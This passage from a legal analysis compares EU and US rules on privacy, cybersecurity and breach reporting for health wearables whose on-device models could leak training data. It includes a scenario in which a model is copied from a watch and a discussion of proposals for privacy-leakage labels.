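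This could matter a great deal for wearables, because manufacturers often receive coded recordings from a clinic that keeps the names. Under the Commission's text, a manufacturer might have argued that neither the recordings nor the model was personal data when held by the manufacturer. An outsider with a patient's ECG could still have used the model to check whether that patient was among those recorded.

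Member governments opposed the change. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft from February, was the first to drop it. In October the governments agreed on a position that keeps the existing definition, as the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had also objected.

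The European Parliament still has to settle its position before the institutions can negotiate a final text. Its talks have stopped because the largest party group is divided, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a statement from Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation that favours simpler rules. The old definition therefore still applies in December 2026.

White reports that the governments' position would also allow more use of sensitive data for training AI and for biometric verification, subject to safeguards. The Commission's version of the biometric exception requires the data, or the means of verification, to be under the user's sole control. This would favour a watch that checks a pulse locally over one that sends it to a server. Consent would remain the main condition for accessing data on a user's device, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation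 Proposal*. The governments would add exceptions for audience measurement and for keeping the device secure.

### Duties that come with selling a product in the EU

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers whether or not they are controllers. It covers products that can connect to a device or network in their intended or foreseeable use, including a Bluetooth watch that its owner never pairs. The Act classes health-monitoring wearables as "important" products, so their makers need an outside assessment unless they follow recognised standards.

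The Act requires products to protect the confidentiality of stored data, "personal or other". This wording is broad enough to include a model's parameters, although the duty depends on the product's risks and does not require perfect secrecy. The Act also requires makers to limit the data a product processes and to let users erase their data permanently. If a watch has a personalised model, erasure ought to include the adjustments that personalised it.

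These design duties start on 11 December 2027, but reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for older products. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. It must send both to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also inform affected users.

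The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the maker's stated purpose determines whether a product is a medical device, so software intended to detect arrhythmias to support a diagnosis is one, while a general fitness tracker is not. The Regulation requires protection against unauthorised access, but makers have to report only serious incidents, such as ones that cause death or a serious decline in health. Secretly copying a model harms nobody's health, so the maker of a certified heart monitor can have weaker duties to report model theft than the maker of an ordinary fitness watch.

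The AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment, as most diagnostic software does. Makers will have to protect these systems against several kinds of attack, including "confidentiality attacks", a term that plausibly covers membership inference and model theft. This duty applies to the product whether or not it processes data on the device.

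Makers do not yet have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties, which an amending law postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The European Parliament announced its approval of the law in June 2026 (*AI Act*, European Parliament, 2026), and the Council gave final approval the same month (*Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, EUbusiness, 2026). The law took effect on 27 July.

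The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, including recognising emotions from biometric data. Software that guesses a wearer's emotions from heartbeat intervals could be one of these uses. Since February 2025, the Act has banned such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

The European Health Data Space, a law on sharing health records, has lighter rules for consumer wellness apps. An app needs a label only if its maker claims that it works with electronic health record systems, and the app's data may enter a health record only with the user's consent. These rules take effect on 26 March 2029 for some kinds of health data and in 2031 for others.

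Data from wellness apps will also be available for approved research from March 2029, unless the user opts out. Companies that hold the data must provide it. A maker that never receives its wearers' heartbeat data should have none to provide, which gives it a practical reason to keep processing on the device.

### The United States: a patchwork of triggers

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects health data only when it is held by healthcare providers that bill electronically, health plans, data clearinghouses, or companies that handle patient data for them. HIPAA covers an ECG taken by a hospital, but usually not an identical recording from a watch that someone bought for themselves. If the wearer sends the recording to a doctor, HIPAA protects the doctor's copy but not the one on the watch.

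HIPAA also stops applying to patient recordings once a hospital has de-identified them. The hospital can either remove 18 kinds of identifier or have an expert certify that the risk of identification is "very small". The 18 include biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints. It is unclear whether an ECG counts as one, although researchers have distinguished about a hundred people by their heartbeats in experiments. A company could train a model on de-identified recordings and sell the model without any duty under HIPAA to test what it reveals.

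The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, fills part of the gap with its Health Breach Notification Rule. The FTC's 2024 update clarified that the rule includes health apps and wearables outside HIPAA, as Help Net Security's *Your wearable knows your heartbeat, but who else does?* notes. The rule covers electronic health records that a company maintains *or offers*, if they are primarily for the individual and have the technical capacity to draw information from several sources.

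Under that wording, a watch that could combine its own readings with data from a phone might count as a health record even if its owner has never synchronised the two. After a breach of unencrypted data, the company must tell the people affected within 60 days of discovering it. If the breach affects at least 500 people, the company must tell the FTC at the same time. Otherwise, it must tell the FTC in an annual report.

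The FTC can also act against deceptive claims, including a false promise that data never leave the device. In some settlements it has made companies delete models. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from health data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. The FTC required this because the collection was unlawful, and it did not have to show that the models leaked anything. EU regulators would also need to consider whether the model itself contained personal data.

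California comes closest to the EDPB's view of models. Since January 2025, its privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems that are "capable of outputting personal information". A language model that reproduces someone's medical history would qualify. A heartbeat classifier outputs only a rhythm label for each recording, and an attacker has to infer from those labels whether someone was in the training data. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether such a classifier qualifies.

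### Inferences and neural data

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024, covers vital signs and bodily measurements. It also covers health information that a company infers from non-health data, including by machine learning. An estimate of illness from someone's walking pattern would therefore be covered even if the movement data were not.

The Act requires consent for collecting health data unless collection is necessary for a product or service the consumer requested, and separate consent for sharing. It defines "collect" to include inferring, deriving and otherwise processing data. A watch that detects atrial fibrillation infers health data, but the duty falls on the company, and it is debatable whether a company "infers" something when its software runs on a customer's wrist and reports nothing back. If that counts as inferring,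 Washington's law resembles the GDPR; otherwise, it doesn't cover local processing. Consumers can sue under the Act, so a court may eventually decide.

Several states have added brain and nerve signals to their privacy laws:

| State | In force | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Signals from the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, if used or meant for identification |
| California | January 2025 | Signals from the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, but not inferences from non-neural data |
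| Connecticut | July 2026 | Signals from the brain and spinal cord only |

An EEG headband that detects seizures measures what California and Connecticut define as neural data, but Colorado's definition may exclude the signal because nobody uses it to identify the wearer. A watch that estimates stress from heartbeat intervals is estimating the state of the nervous system, but California's definition excludes the estimate because heartbeats are not neural data. California may still protect the estimate as health information. All three states regulate companies that collect or control the data, so the headband's maker has a stronger argument that it has no legal duties if the signals stay on the headband.

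### What the FDA looks at

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but under its general wellness policy it does not enforce the usual requirements for low-risk products marketed only for general health. An update in January 2026 extended this policy to some non-invasive sensors that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, if the maker does not present them as a way to diagnose or manage disease. The same optical sensor can therefore be a wellness product or a medical device, depending on what its maker claims.

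Federal law requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet, called "cyber devices", to have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and to list the device's software components. The FDA counts Bluetooth and USB as ways of connecting, so a watch that isn't synchronised can still be a cyber device. Espinosa writes in *AI Model Inversion Attacks on Medical Devices* that the FDA's latest cybersecurity guidance, dated 3 February 2026, expects makers to deal with risks specific to AI. Espinosa's company sells help with FDA applications, so it has an interest in a broad reading of the guidance. An FDA draft from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices is more explicit and includes model theft and data leakage among its examples of threats.

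Neither document gives patients a right to know about a leak. The FDA is mainly concerned with a device's safety and effectiveness, and an attack that only reveals who took part in a study affects neither. Espinosa similarly points out that model inversion, which reconstructs sensitive information from a model, doesn't change the model's predictions.

### A copied watch

Suppose a company sells a heart-rhythm watch in the EU and Washington State. One owner has never paired the watch with a phone or opened an account, so the company has no data about them. The company trained the watch's model on coded recordings from 200 patients at a heart clinic. Someone then copies the model from the chip.

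The company may have no legal claim against a competitor who buys the watch and copies its model. EU trade-secret law generally allows people to take apart a product they lawfully own, unless a contract forbids it. The Cyber Resilience Act probably does not require the company to report the copying, because it defines active exploitation as a malicious person acting on a system without its owner's permission, and here the competitor is the owner.

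The GDPR could still protect the 200 patients. Copying the model is not a breach of personal data if their data cannot be obtained from it. But if an attacker can use the model to tell who took part, the company itself arguably began disclosing personal data with the first watch it sold, because every watch contains the model, and the copying only exposed that disclosure.

If the copying is a breach, the company must tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put the patients at risk. It must also tell the patients if the risk is high, which is plausible when membership reveals heart disease. Because the company knows the patients only by code numbers, it would have to go through the clinic or publish a notice. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would require a report to the regulator only for high-risk breaches and extend the deadline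 to 96 hours.

American law offers the patients much less. The model is not their health record, so the FTC's rule does not seem to apply. HIPAA may bind the clinic, but not a manufacturer that received the recordings with the patients' permission or after they were de-identified. The Washington Act does not require notice of a breach. The state's separate breach law covers records that identify people, and a model's parameters hardly resemble such records.

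The result changes if a thief takes the watch from its owner and copies the stored alerts as well:

| What the attacker copies | Who must be told in the EU | Who must be told in the US |
|---|---|---|
| An anonymous model, from their own watch | Nobody | Nobody |
| A model that reveals training participants, from their own watch | The privacy regulator, and the patients if the risk is high | Probably nobody |
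| Model and alerts from a stolen fitness watch | The cybersecurity authorities and affected users | Possibly the owner, then the FTC in an annual report |
| Model and alerts from a stolen watch certified as a medical device | Nobody because of the owner's alerts alone, unless someone's health suffers | Possibly the owner, then the FTC in an annual report |

The table's entries for the stolen watches leave out the patients, whose position in the EU is the same whichever watch the attacker uses. The GDPR probably gives the owner no right to hear from the company about the alerts, because the company never controlled them. The owner at least knows that the watch is missing, and a warning that the watch's memory can be read would be more useful to people who still have theirs. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to inform users suits that warning better, though without user accounts the company would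 have to publish it or show it through a software update.

Every deadline starts when the company learns of the attack or, under the FTC's rule, when it reasonably should have. An offline watch can't alert the company, and copying a model leaves the original in place, so the company would probably find out from a researcher, a rival product or a news report, if at all.

### Would a leakage label help?

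The most direct proposal for reform concerns privacy and security labels for connected products, which researchers have modelled on food labels. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission approved a voluntary security label. Paul and colleagues object that such labels describe fixed safeguards and general properties. A buyer might learn that a watch encrypts its data and processes it locally, but not what someone could infer from its results.

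They propose reporting measured leakage under stated assumptions: which outputs an attacker sees, how detailed they are, and what else the attacker knows. Their measure is the attacker's advantage,

advantage = attacker's performance − performance without the outputs

In their experiments with a yes-or-no movement sensor, the advantage over guessing is 16 to 21 percentage points with shuffled outputs and 42 to 53 points with the outputs in order. A label that gave only the first result would be accurate but misleading, so labels have to state the assumptions next to the number.

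Paul and colleagues also suggest an easier check before a product goes on sale. The developer trains a simple model to predict something private from the outputs, in the order a real attacker would see them. If the model succeeds, the outputs are high-risk, however coarse they look. If it fails, a better attack might still work. The developer could also run the test before and after combining results over short, slightly irregular periods, to see whether that protects the wearer.

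Manufacturers could object that the number depends heavily on how leakage is measured. By one estimate in the same research, shuffled movement outputs carry 25 to 28% of the information needed to identify an activity. One company could print that figure, while a rival whose product leaks just as much could print 67%, the accuracy an attacker can reach when the outputs are in order. Regulators would therefore have to specify the test as well as the format.

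Testing also costs money. Three levels of detail (label, score and embedding), two assumptions about order and four private traits make 24 tests. A company that repeated them for six software updates a year would run 144. Computers could do most of this automatically, but someone has to recruit volunteers, record their data and establish the facts that the attack is meant to infer. Large manufacturers already run such studies, but the maker of a cheap ECG patch might not be able to afford them.

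Claims about training data are hard to test with few people. To show with 95% confidence that an attack's false-positive rate is below 1%, a tester needs to try it on about 300 people whose data was not used in training and get no false positives, because 0.99^300 ≈ 5%. These people should come from the same kind of study as those whose data was used, and a clinic with 200 patients cannot supply 300. Testing would often be hardest for the groups whose presence in the training data reveals the most about them.

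There is also little evidence to base a standard for heart signals on. Paul and colleagues tested only movement, and they warn that other signals or stronger attackers could change the results. A label could also go out of date if someone published a better attack, even if the product stayed the same. They reply that leakage always has to be measured against a stated attacker, which is reasonable for engineers but hard to explain on a product label.

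A label could start with facts that are easy to report: which results leave the device and how often, whether the chip's memory is locked, and whether the model adapts to its wearer. For a model trained with differential privacy, the maker could add ε and whether the guarantee covers a single heartbeat or all of a person's data. Regulators could then reserve attack tests for models trained on people with a particular disease, where membership in the training data matters most. The Health Data Space's label for wellness apps could carry this information, but it covers only apps that claim to work with health records, so a watch that shares nothing would not need one.

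Other proposals would change when these laws apply. In 2019, Germany's privacy regulators asked for the GDPR's design duties to cover manufacturers as well as controllers. The Cyber Resilience Act now meets part of that request by placing security duties on manufacturers. In the US, a bill that Senator Bill Cassidy introduced in November 2025 would extend protections like HIPAA's to health apps and wearables. If such a law still applied only when a company received the data, it would help customers of cloud services far more than people whose watches don't sync.
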